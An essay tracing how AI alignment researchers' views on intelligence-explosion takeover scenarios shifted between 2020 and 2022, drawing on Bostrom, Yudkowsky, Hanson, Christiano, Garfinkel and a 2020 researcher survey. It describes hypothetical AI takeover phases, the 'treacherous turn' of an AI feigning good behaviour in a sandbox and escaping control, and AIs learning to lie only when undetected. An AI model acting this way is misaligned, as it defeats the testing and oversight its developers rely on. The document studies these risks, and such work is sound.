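# How alignment researchers moved away from intelligence-explosion takeover stories, 2020–2022

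## The intelligence-explosion takeover story before 2020

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to behave according to the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Through the 2000s and most of the 2010s, one account dominated discussion of how this could go catastrophically wrong. In this account, a project builds an AI that can do AI research. The AI repeatedly improves its own design, and after hours or perhaps months it is far more capable than all human institutions combined. If its goals conflict with human survival, it takes control of the world, and people get no second attempt. Between 2020 and 2022, much alignment writing stopped relying on this account, while a minority, chiefly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, continued to defend it.

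"Alignment researchers" is a loose label that covers the staff of MIRI and of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, safety teams at AI companies, some academics, and a number of independent writers. They have done much of their arguing on blogs and on the forum LessWrong. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI under another name in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, and the organisation only later turned to the safety problems that such AI would pose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Oxford institute in 2005. Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote most of the texts that gave the takeover story its standard form.

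### Good's argument and the 2008 debate

The core idea is older than either organisation. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). This machine would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good mentioned the danger only in that last condition, and the paper opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

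Good described a single step, but an explosion needs that step to repeat, with a first AI creating a second, the second creating a third, and each one better at AI research than its maker. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from the research organisation Forethought, traces to Yudkowsky in 2001. Around that time, Yudkowsky also drew a conclusion about power that Good had not. Burden and colleagues quote what he called his default scenario, in which the first self-modifying AI to pass human level would, at least potentially, have nearly absolute physical power over the world, simply because it could improve so fast.

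In late 2008 Yudkowsky defended this view on a blog against the economist Robin Hanson, and MIRI later collected the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is slang for an intelligence explosion inside one system or project.) Hanson asked his readers to imagine a firm, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, in secret, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He then cited Douglas Engelbart as a real case that came close. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers were unusually good tools for making better tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. A few years later he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson argued that a few key insights are never enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small ones, which accumulate across a large community of builders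 and users. He added that leaks and shared standards let competitors copy a leader, and that this was the main reason farming and industry had produced less lopsided winners than some earlier transitions. He asked why people who wouldn't believe UberTool's business plan should believe the same plan when the staff are AIs.

Yudkowsky's answer relied mainly on cumulative advantage and what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. He thought these two factors explained why human brains had taken over the planet and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's mouse makes a programmer somewhat faster without changing the programmer's brain, while an AI that finds a better learning algorithm can then use that algorithm itself.

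### How much does intelligence earn when reinvested?

Five years later, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to turn the quarrel into a quantitative question about how much intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He used the first nuclear reactor as an illustration, but said the analogy did not prove anything. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago in 1942 had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because about 0.6% of the neutrons from fission arrive late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough on their own to give a *k* of 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

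Yudkowsky sketched three possible worlds on this pattern. In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain requires exponentially more computing power, so that work *w* yields an improvement of only log(*w*), and reinvesting the proceeds adds almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", AIs join a world economy that already behaves like a nuclear pile with *k* slightly above 1. Growth speeds up gradually, and no single AI matters much compared with billions of people and the rest of the economy. He attributed this view roughly to Hanson, noting that Hanson had not confirmed it. In the "intelligence explosion", the first AI with sustainable returns rewrites its software, or buys or steals servers, without waiting for new chip factories. It learns to predict protein structures, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and uses the resulting proteins to start building its own molecular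 factories.

Yudkowsky's evidence for an intelligence explosion came mainly from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so larger minds do not seem to require exponentially more selection. And people have never been able to use the gains from farming or science to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons, as an AI could use its gains to improve its hardware and code. Yudkowsky called his summary of the fossil record "incredibly oversimplified". The fossil record is also weak evidence about the returns an engineer would get, because evolution and engineers may face different difficulties.

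### Bostrom's relation

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the story to a wide public. At the centre of its chapter on speed stands a small equation:

dI/dt = O / R

Here *I* is the system's intelligence. *O*, optimisation power, is the effort going into improving it. *R*, recalcitrance, is how hard the system is to improve. The relation defines recalcitrance, so it cannot be false. Its predictions depend on how *O* and *R* change as the system gets smarter.

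Suppose the AI does the work itself, so that effort is proportional to intelligence: *O* = *cI*. If recalcitrance stays constant, then dI/dt = (*c*/*R*)*I*, which has the solution I(t) = I₀e^((c/R)t). This is exponential growth, so every doubling takes the same time. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, say *R* = *a*/*I*, the equation becomes dI/dt = (*c*/*a*)*I*², with the solution I(t) = I₀ / (1 − (c/a)I₀t). Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, though some physical limit would take over long before then. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows at a constant rate. In the table, all three cases start at the same rate, which would give one doubling a year if recalcitrance stayed constant.

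| Recalcitrance | Growth | Months for the first, second and third doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | Linear | 17, 35, 69 |
| Stays constant | Exponential | 12, 12, 12 |
| Falls in inverse proportion to intelligence | Faster than exponential | 8.7, 4.3, 2.2 |

So self-improvement alone does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. Even an AI that did all of its own research could slow down if the remaining discoveries got harder quickly enough.

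Bostrom thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system further, would probably be low around human level. A single missing insight might come after everything else was ready, a system could read the whole internet, and its owners could buy far more hardware. The effort put into improving the system would also rise, first because success attracts money and then because the system would reach what he called the crossover, the point beyond which its own work drives most of its further improvement. He defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes to days, a moderate one as months or years, and a slow one as decades or centuries, and concluded that fast or moderate looked likely. Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on the book, laid out the chapter's argument in ten steps in *Superintelligence 6* and said she did not think it held. One reply in the discussion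 there, which looks right in hindsight, was that an AI would already have read most of the internet and used whatever cheap hardware it could on its way to human level.

### From a lead to a takeover

Takeoff speed mattered to Bostrom because it affects whether one project can gain a decisive strategic advantage, his term for a lead large enough for complete world domination. Grace (2014) summarises his reasoning in *Superintelligence 7*. In past technology races, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead, so if takeoff lasts days, the leader finishes before the runner-up begins. If takeoff lasts longer, whether the leader pulls away depends on the shape of the growth curve. For example, two projects could follow identical paths six months apart, with neither making a mistake or hiding anything. Under constant recalcitrance, with capability doubling every year, the leader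 is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. On the falling-recalcitrance path in the table, the leader is 1.5 times as capable when the follower starts and 20 times as capable eleven months later.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives two reasons why a system with such a lead would use it against people. A system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a very capable one could be pursuing almost anything. And nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without the risk of being switched off. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017) accordingly reconstructs the book's central thesis as the claim that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility and that human extinction is a plausible default outcome of one.

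*Superintelligence 8* describes the takeover in four phases. First, researchers build a "seed AI" that gets better at helping to improve itself. Second, the AI becomes the main source of its own improvement and acquires whatever abilities it still lacks in strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons research. Third, it prepares in secret, forming a long-term plan, acting friendly and, if necessary, escaping human control. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing its opponents.

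The treacherous turn is the AI's move from the covert phase to the open one, and it is the part of the story that most undermines ordinary safety testing. Bostrom imagined developers who have seen AI become safer as it became smarter. They keep their seed AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and release it once it behaves as well as they could ask. But an AI with hostile goals that is still too weak to win has every reason to behave well in the sandbox, so the developers would see good results whether or not it was hostile. Past some level of ability, becoming smarter makes such an AI more dangerous instead of safer.

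If a treacherous turn is combined with a fast takeoff, nobody can learn from failure. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that under a fast takeoff, researchers must have the whole theory of alignment ready beforehand, with no slightly weaker systems to test it on, though a careful first developer could then do everything right without having to persuade any government. Under a gradual takeoff, there is time to experiment and involve governments, and the outcome depends much more on ordinary political and economic competition. The dispute about speed was therefore also about what alignment researchers should work on.

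### Four claims inside one story

People usually argued for or against this story as a whole, but it contains at least four claims, each of which can be true without the others.

One claim in the story is that takeoff is fast, meaning only that it is short. Even so, the terms are confusing, because Paul Christiano later defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, which would be far quicker than Bostrom's slow takeoff.

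Another is that takeoff is discontinuous, meaning that some advance lands well above the earlier trend. Takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous. The steepest curve in the table still passes through every level on the way up, and an observer with good measurements could watch it bend. A jump can also happen without self-improvement. Yudkowsky's favourite example of a jump was the atomic bomb, which had no slightly weaker version the year before and did not improve itself.

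The claim that one system gets far ahead of the rest depends on speed, but also on how easily rivals can copy, buy or steal what the leader has. Grace pointed out that the copies of an AI could together outperform all of humanity and still hold no strategic advantage if different parties controlled them.

The last claim is that self-improvement drives the process. Hanson could accept much of this. In a combustion world, AIs help make better AIs, but the work is spread across a whole economy. A takeoff could also begin with people spending heavily on hardware, well before any crossover.

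Yudkowsky warned in 2013 that his three worlds combined several possibly independent dimensions into one. The warning had little effect on how people told the story, and critics such as Ben Garfinkel and Tom Adamczewski later questioned the links between the story's claims.

Hanson had disputed the intelligence-explosion story since 2008, Bostrom himself did not rule out a slow takeoff, and Grace gave part of her reading group's page on decisive strategic advantage to a dissent by Christiano. Christiano wrote in 2014 that new technologies usually spread. He argued that a small group with an advantage tends to sell or lease it, and that the rest of the world still out-researches the group unless the advantage is enormous. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete everyone else. With a 1,000-fold gain, he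 added in the comments, the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought such a large jump was conceivable but unlikely, and he agreed with Bostrom that very fast progress could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without progress that fast, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

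## What 75 safety and governance researchers believed in August 2020

Hanson, Grace and Christiano had all published doubts about the takeover story by 2014. By 2020 there were more critics and several rival accounts of how AI could end in disaster, most of them in blog posts, but it was unclear which accounts specialists believed. To find out, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*) sent an online survey to 135 researchers in August 2020, and 75 of them (56%) replied. The researchers worked on AI safety or on AI governance, the study of how governments and companies should manage the technology. Some were independent, and the others worked at organisations such as MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field.

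### Five scenarios and "other"

Respondents had to imagine that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Given that, they gave the probability of each of five scenarios and of something else. Two of the five came from Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, which describes disasters that don't require a sudden takeover by one machine.

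| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and they fail catastrophically once they are capable enough |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future |
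| War | Developments in AI worsen a war between humans, which becomes an existential catastrophe |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war |
| Other | Anything else |

In the "Superintelligence" scenario, a short version of the older takeover story, "a single AI system with goals that are hostile to humanity" quickly becomes capable enough for "complete world domination" and leaves a future with very little that people value. Clarke and colleagues later thought the label was probably a mistake because Bostrom's book of that name describes many scenarios, though they believed this was the one most readers remembered.

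The five named scenarios had similar median probabilities, between 10% and 12.5%, and "other" had a median of 20%. These medians add up to well under 100% because a few respondents gave each scenario a very high probability, which raises an average but barely moves a median. The averages were 15–18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other". For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%, and at least one person gave it 70% or more.

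These percentages are shares of the total risk, which could itself be large or small. Scott Alexander, who had access to the unpublished full paper, reported in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021) that the median estimate of an AI catastrophe was about 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. Multiplying this median by the median share for the "Superintelligence" scenario suggests that a typical respondent gave that scenario about a 1% chance of happening. This figure is rough because the median answers to the two questions may have come from different people.

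These researchers still worried about hostile or misdirected machines. When Clarke and colleagues added up each person's probabilities for "Superintelligence" and the two Christiano scenarios, the median total was 50%. So half of the typical respondent's concern was about AI systems with the wrong goals taking control of the future, but only a modest part of that half required one system to do it quickly. Most of the other half went to human conflict, deliberate misuse and the catch-all option. Some respondents described their "other" scenarios in comments, and most of these scenarios had never been written up publicly.

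The even spread surprised Alexander, who had expected war and misuse to score higher than a futuristic takeover, if only because people could destroy themselves with weaker AI before anyone built a superintelligence. He reported that respondents tended to worry slightly more about scenarios close to their own work. People in policy gave more weight to war and misuse, but the difference was only about 10% versus 15%.

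Respondents also disagreed a lot, even though the medians were similar. On average, an individual's answer for "Superintelligence" was 13 percentage points away from the mean. That is nearly half the roughly 28 points that would have resulted if respondents had split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different option. But there were no obvious camps, and Clarke later reported only weak correlations between the scenarios, so someone's view of one was little help in predicting their view of another. He added that the correlations might have been stronger if respondents had not been told to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

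Respondents also had little confidence in their own estimates. On a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die), their median confidence rating was 2.

### Why 69% gave the old story a lower probability

Nobody had asked the field this question in 2014, so there are no earlier answers to compare with those from 2020. The evidence for a change comes from a separate question, to which 69% of respondents reported that they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in AI safety or governance.

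Selective replies could not easily have produced all of this large majority. If all 75 people answered the question, 69% is about 52 people. Even if none of the 60 people who ignored the survey had lowered their estimate, those 52 would still be 38% of everyone invited. But the figure shows only the direction of the change, so a respondent who went from 80% to 10% counts the same as one who went from 15% to 12%.

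Clarke and colleagues also warned against reading this result as a sign that researchers had lost confidence in fast takeoff. Respondents might have come to think that other catastrophes were more likely to happen first, without finding the premises of the old story any less plausible. For example, a researcher in 2014 might have given the "Superintelligence" scenario a 6% chance and all other AI catastrophes together a 2% chance. The scenario then made up 6/(6 + 2), or 75%, of her total. If reading about influence-seeking AIs and AI-driven wars led her to raise the combined chance of the others to 10% by 2020, the scenario's share would fall by half, to 6/(6 + 10), or 37.5%, even though her view of takeoff had not changed.

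This could easily have happened, because almost all of the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, as Clarke and colleagues noted. Someone who joined the field in 2014 had few other named scenarios to choose from.

How much of the 69% this explains depends on what respondents thought they were reporting, and the published wording is just "probability estimate". If they meant the scenario's share of the total risk, new rival scenarios could lower it a lot, as in the example. If they meant the chance of it happening at all, rival scenarios lower it only because one of them might happen first. In the example, that would reduce the probability from 6% to about 5.5%, and few people would remember such a small drop years later as a change of mind. In that case, most of the 69% probably did come to doubt something in the story itself.

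It is hard to tell which part of the scenario respondents doubted. It combines speed, a single dominant system and hostile goals, and doubt about any one of these would have lowered a respondent's probability for the whole. The scenario also doesn't require recursive self-improvement. Alexander's gloss allows for AIs that speed up their own development, but also for a world in which five times as much spending on computing power happens to buy a vastly smarter machine. So the 69% cannot be a count of people who rejected the intelligence explosion.

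The scenarios also overlapped. Christiano wrote in *What failure looks like* that with a fast enough takeoff, he would expect something closer to the familiar caricature, with the same problems occurring inside one laboratory instead of across the world. A respondent who expected this could reasonably have classed it as either "Superintelligence" or part 2 of his essay.

The definition of the catastrophe was also a problem, because it covered any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out in the LessWrong discussion of the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* that this seems to include a nuclear war in 2050 that AI did not cause but that a well-behaved advanced AI would have prevented. The survey's designers had meant to include such cases but had not made this clear, and one respondent remembered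 being unsure whether to count them. Respondents who did count them would have had a reason to give more weight to war or "other" and less to the takeover story. Schuett guessed that most respondents never thought of the issue, and he told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

People who now think a story is naive may also misremember how firmly they once believed it, either overestimating their belief or forgetting they ever held it. The starting point also varied, since a person's first year in the field could be 2005 or 2019. Belief might have declined somewhat even without new arguments. When "Superintelligence" was the best-known case for working on AI safety, the people who joined were probably those who found it unusually convincing, and unusually strong first impressions tend to weaken.

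### Changed minds or new people?

Hanson had noticed a change before the survey. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, his reply to Christiano's 2019 essay, he wrote that he had heard many people say they were "now less worried about foom" but had new worries just as serious. He had argued against foom for a decade, but he took no credit for the change and complained that almost nobody had shown interest in his critique. He thought the new worries were poorly supported too.

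Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute who had become a critic of the classic argument, gave a more detailed account in the summer of 2020 in an online question-and-answer session, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. He was confident that there had been "a real shift in average views" over the previous three years, mainly among effective altruists concerned with the long-term future, a broader group than the survey's. He thought they had become less inclined to expect AI to advance in sudden jumps or arrive very early, and had begun to worry about a wider range of dangers. He recalled that a few years earlier, people had seriously wondered whether it made sense to start a doctorate in machine learning, because it might be too late by the time they graduated.

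Garfinkel did not think new evidence could explain the whole shift. He said people could have made many of the arguments for continuous progress more than a decade earlier, and some had been made then. He suspected that people had deferred too much to one another and that nobody had put enough effort into testing the classic arguments soon after Bostrom's book came out. He also admitted that his memory of the earlier mood might be exaggerated.

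One commenter in the same discussion disagreed with much of this. In the commenter's experience, most people who had a considered view in 2017 still held roughly the same one. The commenter attributed the change to the arrival of younger researchers who had studied machine learning and tended to agree with Christiano more than with MIRI. The commenter also dated the change earlier. By the summer of 2017, they had heard a lot of talk, including from staff at important organisations, that something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model" of AI risk.

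Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher whom the commenter had named as one of these newcomers, replied that his experience was closer to Garfinkel's. He said neither he nor the others named had started out in machine learning. He suspected they had all moved into it because they disagreed with MIRI's approach and thought machine learning work would be more useful. The commenter accepted the correction but maintained that more people with a machine learning background had been joining.

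The survey helps with this dispute because 69% of respondents reported that their own estimates had fallen. New arrivals can change a field's average opinion without anyone changing their mind, but they can't explain those reports. Unless the respondents' memories were badly wrong, much of the change happened within individuals. It could still have happened early, as the commenter thought, since the 69% would include someone who joined in 2012 and lost confidence in the story by 2016.

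Researchers' testimony about what their colleagues believe deserves some caution. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers generally did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but wrongly predicted that their colleagues generally did. Someone who misjudges the field in this way could later correct the mistake and think the field had shifted. Garfinkel had raised a similar possibility, saying that people often underestimated how uncertain and optimistic prominent members of the community were.

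The change came before the best-known arguments about it. The debates between Yudkowsky and his critics that MIRI published in late 2021 took place more than a year after the survey, so they cannot have caused the opinions it recorded.

### Later surveys

No later survey of alignment researchers appears to have repeated the question, so it is unknown whether the median for the "Superintelligence" scenario has since risen or fallen. Rob Bensinger surveyed people at several of the same organisations in May 2021 (*"Existential risk from AI" survey results*), but asked about the overall level of risk. Other surveys of the field have covered timelines and research priorities.

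The closest thing to a follow-up is *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean's summary of interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many of them still saw takeover by a misaligned AI as the main threat, though McLean met more opposition to the standard views than he had expected. Four thought a hard takeoff likely, though they differed on how hard, and one thought it unlikely. These counts cannot be compared with the 2020 percentages because not every interview covered every topic, but they are still a reason not to assume that belief in a very fast takeoff kept declining.

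Self-improvement has meanwhile become a common subject among people who build AI. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves. The sample was small and probably tilted towards people interested in the subject, because 157 of the 182 researchers invited did not take part and some of the recruiting relied on published work about self-improvement. A year later, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, joined senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic as co-authors of Chan, Winter and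 colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

However, the people Field and colleagues interviewed mostly feared something other than the 2020 survey's "Superintelligence" scenario. In 18 of the 25 interviews, people worried that automated research would make every other AI risk worse, and in 17 they worried that institutions would fail to keep up. In 16, they also raised technical doubts about explosive growth, for instance because computing power might run short. Someone with these views could worry a great deal about recursive self-improvement and still think it unlikely that a single hostile system would take over the world.

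## Garfinkel and Adamczewski on the gaps in the classic argument

More than a year before the August 2020 survey, Tom Adamczewski pointed out in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) that people worried about AI were giving quite different reasons for their concern, and that many of the newer reasons omitted a premise the older ones had depended on. He wrote the essay at the Future of Humanity Institute and credited many of its ideas to his colleague Ben Garfinkel, so the essay and Garfinkel's own work from 2018 to 2020 are closer to one critique than two.

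Adamczewski identified three features of the argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*: the danger comes from AI with the wrong goals, one system's abilities jump far above the earlier trend, and the likely result is an existential catastrophe. He argued that without the jump, three of Bostrom's steps towards that result lose their support.

Three parts of the classic argument are weaker if AI progress is gradual. The first is the decisive strategic advantage. To take over the world, an AI has to be far more capable than the other AIs that people could use against it, not just smarter than people, and with gradual progress the best system at any moment has near-equals. The second is the claim that developers can't learn by trial and error, which is hard to maintain if they have spent years finding and repairing faults in slightly weaker systems. The third is the treacherous turn, for which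 an AI has to hide its goals and judge correctly when to act. Earlier AIs would have the same motive and less skill, and some of them would presumably lie badly or act too soon.

The first two steps depend somewhat less on a jump than Adamczewski thought, because very fast progress can have some of the same effects. If progress is fast enough, a lead of a few months can become decisive without any jump, and developers may have only days to learn from each level of ability. The treacherous turn depends more on a jump, since even a brief series of AI systems that were bad at deception would be a warning if anyone was watching.

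The newer arguments mostly did not depend on a jump in AI capabilities. Christiano and Grace still worried about AI with the wrong goals, but their arguments only required AIs in general to become more powerful than people, not one AI to get far ahead of the others. Other writers set aside the alignment problem and worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition intense enough to erode what people value. Adamczewski thought these arguments were less detailed than Bostrom's, and that the dangers unrelated to alignment were rarely existential in scale. He asked people in the field to say which argument motivated them, since someone worried about war should support different work from someone worried about a treacherous turn.

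### A brain in a box

Garfinkel had once found the classic arguments convincing. By 2018 he had enough doubts to give a conference talk called *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, which caused some commotion among effective altruists. He explained his doubts at length to Howie Lempel of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, in an interview recorded in about 2019 and published in summer 2020 as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020).

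Garfinkel thought the many people who had already dismissed the arguments had some good reasons. Even the people who used the standard thought experiments, such as an AI that seizes the world's resources to make paperclips, considered them unrealistic. Nobody could describe the disaster as concretely as they could describe a pandemic. Bostrom's book had little about machine learning, and Garfinkel recalled that its chapter on giving AI goals had about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Steven Pinker and others had also argued that AI developers would have strong incentives to make their systems safe, just as engineers have strong incentives to stop bridges from falling down.

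But these are reasons to suspect an argument before reading it, and they don't identify a mistake in it. So Garfinkel had not found them decisive while he still believed the argument, and thought it somewhat irresponsible to publish confident rebuttals without studying what the other side had written. He tried instead to find the steps that failed.

Garfinkel's first objection was to the "brain in a box" scenario, a phrase he borrowed from Yudkowsky for an assumption he thought many presentations of AI risk left in the background. In this scenario, for years there are only narrow AI systems, such as self-driving cars and programs that diagnose diseases from images, and they don't change the world very much. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, someone has a single system that is roughly as good as a person at almost every kind of thinking. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written a great deal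 about what such a system might do next, but Garfinkel asked why anyone should expect it to arrive in a world that earlier AI had changed so little.

He described a "smooth expansion" as one alternative. In this scenario, AI systems collectively learn to do more of the tasks that people do each year, while individual systems become broader, work over longer periods and need less supervision. AI systems don't gain abilities in the same order as people. A computer beat the best human chess player long before any computer could fold laundry. So by the time one system can do everything a person can, it probably does most of those things far better, and many other very capable systems already exist. There may never be a moment when the most advanced AI resembles a human mind on a computer.

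Garfinkel's colleague Eric Drexler offered another alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence*, where he argued that very general systems might never matter much. Specialised systems often do better at a given task, and Garfinkel noted that researchers found it easier to train a program to play one Atari game than to train one to play them all. Economies and large organisms also tend towards specialisation as they grow. And if general systems are the dangerous ones, cautious developers have a reason to avoid them. Garfinkel did not choose between the two alternatives. He thought the most likely outcome might be gradual but untidy, with a mixture of systems that would be hard to describe in advance.

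The Atari argument has held up poorly, because within a few years companies were selling single language models that could write code, translate and answer legal questions. Garfinkel's point about uneven abilities has held up much better. The same models were far better than most people at some tasks but made mistakes that a child would avoid, and hundreds of millions of people were using them well before anyone could plausibly say that they matched humans at everything.

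### Sudden emergence and explosive aftermath

The brain-in-a-box story covers the period before human-level AI, and the intelligence explosion comes after it. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, calls the first "sudden emergence", in which mostly inconsequential systems give way abruptly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly anything a human mind can. He calls the second "explosive aftermath", in which abilities shoot up once AGI exists. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* describes sudden emergence as a discontinuity to AGI "rather than from" it, and notes that people who talk about a hard takeoff often leave unclear which of the two they mean.

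Human-level AI could arrive suddenly without very fast progress following, and very fast progress could come without a sudden arrival. A laboratory might unexpectedly build a human-level system that then improves slowly because it needs enormous computers and the next discoveries are hard. Or AI might gradually take over research, with everyone watching, until progress becomes extremely fast.

A simple model shows how the gradual version could work. Suppose AI does a fraction *f* of the work of AI research in no time at all, people do the rest at their usual speed, and neither can be skipped. Research then goes faster by a factor of

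1 / (1 − *f*)

With half of the work automated, research goes twice as fast. If automation then rises by ten percentage points a year, research goes 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10 times as fast over the next four years, and in the fifth year, when all the work is automated, the speedup has no limit. This path still ends in an explosion, at least in this simple calculation, but it isn't sudden in Garfinkel's sense, because anyone could see research speeding up for years beforehand. If faster research also made automation rise faster, the warning period would be shorter.

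This is why much of the older argument can survive his criticism. Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's reasoning is best read as a conditional claim: if an AI better than people at everything, including AI research, were put into a world without other advanced AI, it would improve very quickly. Garfinkel could accept that. His criticism applies when someone treats the thought experiment as a forecast and assumes that the first such AI will appear in such a world. On this reading, the old argument is sound in the abstract, but its users have applied it too literally. It gives good reason to expect very fast progress eventually, but no reason to expect the years before that to be uneventful.

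Getting sudden emergence as well requires a threshold. Yudkowsky's nuclear pile had one, below which the reaction dies out. But AI research doesn't have to sustain itself in this way, because people already keep it going, and an AI that speeds them up by 5% is useful long before any AI could carry on alone. A threshold would matter most if partial ability were almost worthless, for example because original research requires several skills at once and an AI lacking one of them is hardly any help. People at MIRI tended to expect something like this, because they thought AGI would depend on new insights that are useful only in combination, like the parts of an atomic bomb. Their critics saw no clear reason to think intelligence works that way. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what general intelligence is made of, which was very hard to settle in 2020 because nobody had built it.

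Like Garfinkel's group, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found the case for a jump weak. It reviewed the reasons for treating AI as an exception to the usual pattern of technology and found them "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

One weakness in the argument for an explosive aftermath is that research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If AI research follows the same pattern, what Bostrom calls recalcitrance rises as the technology improves.

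That is a serious objection to assuming constant returns, but the chip figures don't rule out an explosion. Over the same decades, the density of transistors on chips rose more than a millionfold. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, their number could have grown by far more than 18 times, and the extra labour would have outweighed the growing difficulty.

Bottlenecks are a stronger objection. AI progress needs faster chips, more memory, better algorithms and experiments that take time to run, and the slowest of these can hold back the rest. In the simple model above, if 5% of the work stays at human speed, research can never go more than 20 times as fast, however capable the AI becomes. That would still fit two decades of research into a year, but the speedup would be limited. Whether such a limit exists depends on facts about experiments and factories that the classic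 texts barely discussed.

### What gradual progress would change

Garfinkel thought a smoother path would make people better prepared, but he did not think it would make AI safe. He compared it to climate change, which governments have handled poorly even with decades of warning. People are still much better off knowing roughly how much the climate will change than if they woke up one morning to a different one.

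The larger benefit, in his view, was that smaller failures would come first. If companies and governments were already using thousands of advanced systems, and the way people trained them had some basic flaw, he told Lempel and colleagues in an interview, someone "should probably have noticed" by then. A moderately capable system would mislead its designers or do something else it shouldn't, and the damage would be well short of the end of the world.

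Garfinkel was less convinced that many AIs would keep one another in check. In the question-and-answer session that followed the interview, he wrote that if most powerful systems were willing to cause human extinction, their rivalry would be little comfort, just as endangered gorillas shouldn't count on warring human communities to balance each other out. He valued gradual progress instead for the chance to learn from mistakes.

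The chance to catch failures early helps only if people can fix them. A system with slightly wrong goals may be profitable enough that its owner keeps selling it, and a fault can be obvious for years before anyone knows how to remove it. Correcting the visible failures might even make matters worse. If developers retrain every AI they catch lying, they may end up with honest AIs or with AIs that lie only when they won't get caught. So early failures weaken the case for a treacherous turn but don't refute it.

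Garfinkel was also optimistic because he thought that an AI's goals and abilities usually take shape together. In the classic picture, as he described it, AI instead becomes steadily more intelligent while a separate project tries to work out what goals to give it, and disaster follows if that project doesn't succeed in time. On his view, if a company trained a simulated cleaning robot only to minimise dust, its designers would see it doing foolish and destructive things and realise that they had chosen the wrong aim. They would notice this long before the robot could learn to take over the world, and probably before it could even open a door. To build anything more ambitious, they would first need better ways of teaching AI what people want.

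Garfinkel wrote that a catastrophe would happen only if a promising training method produced AIs that would kill everyone, and people missed the problem until they had built such an AI. He was sceptical of both conditions.

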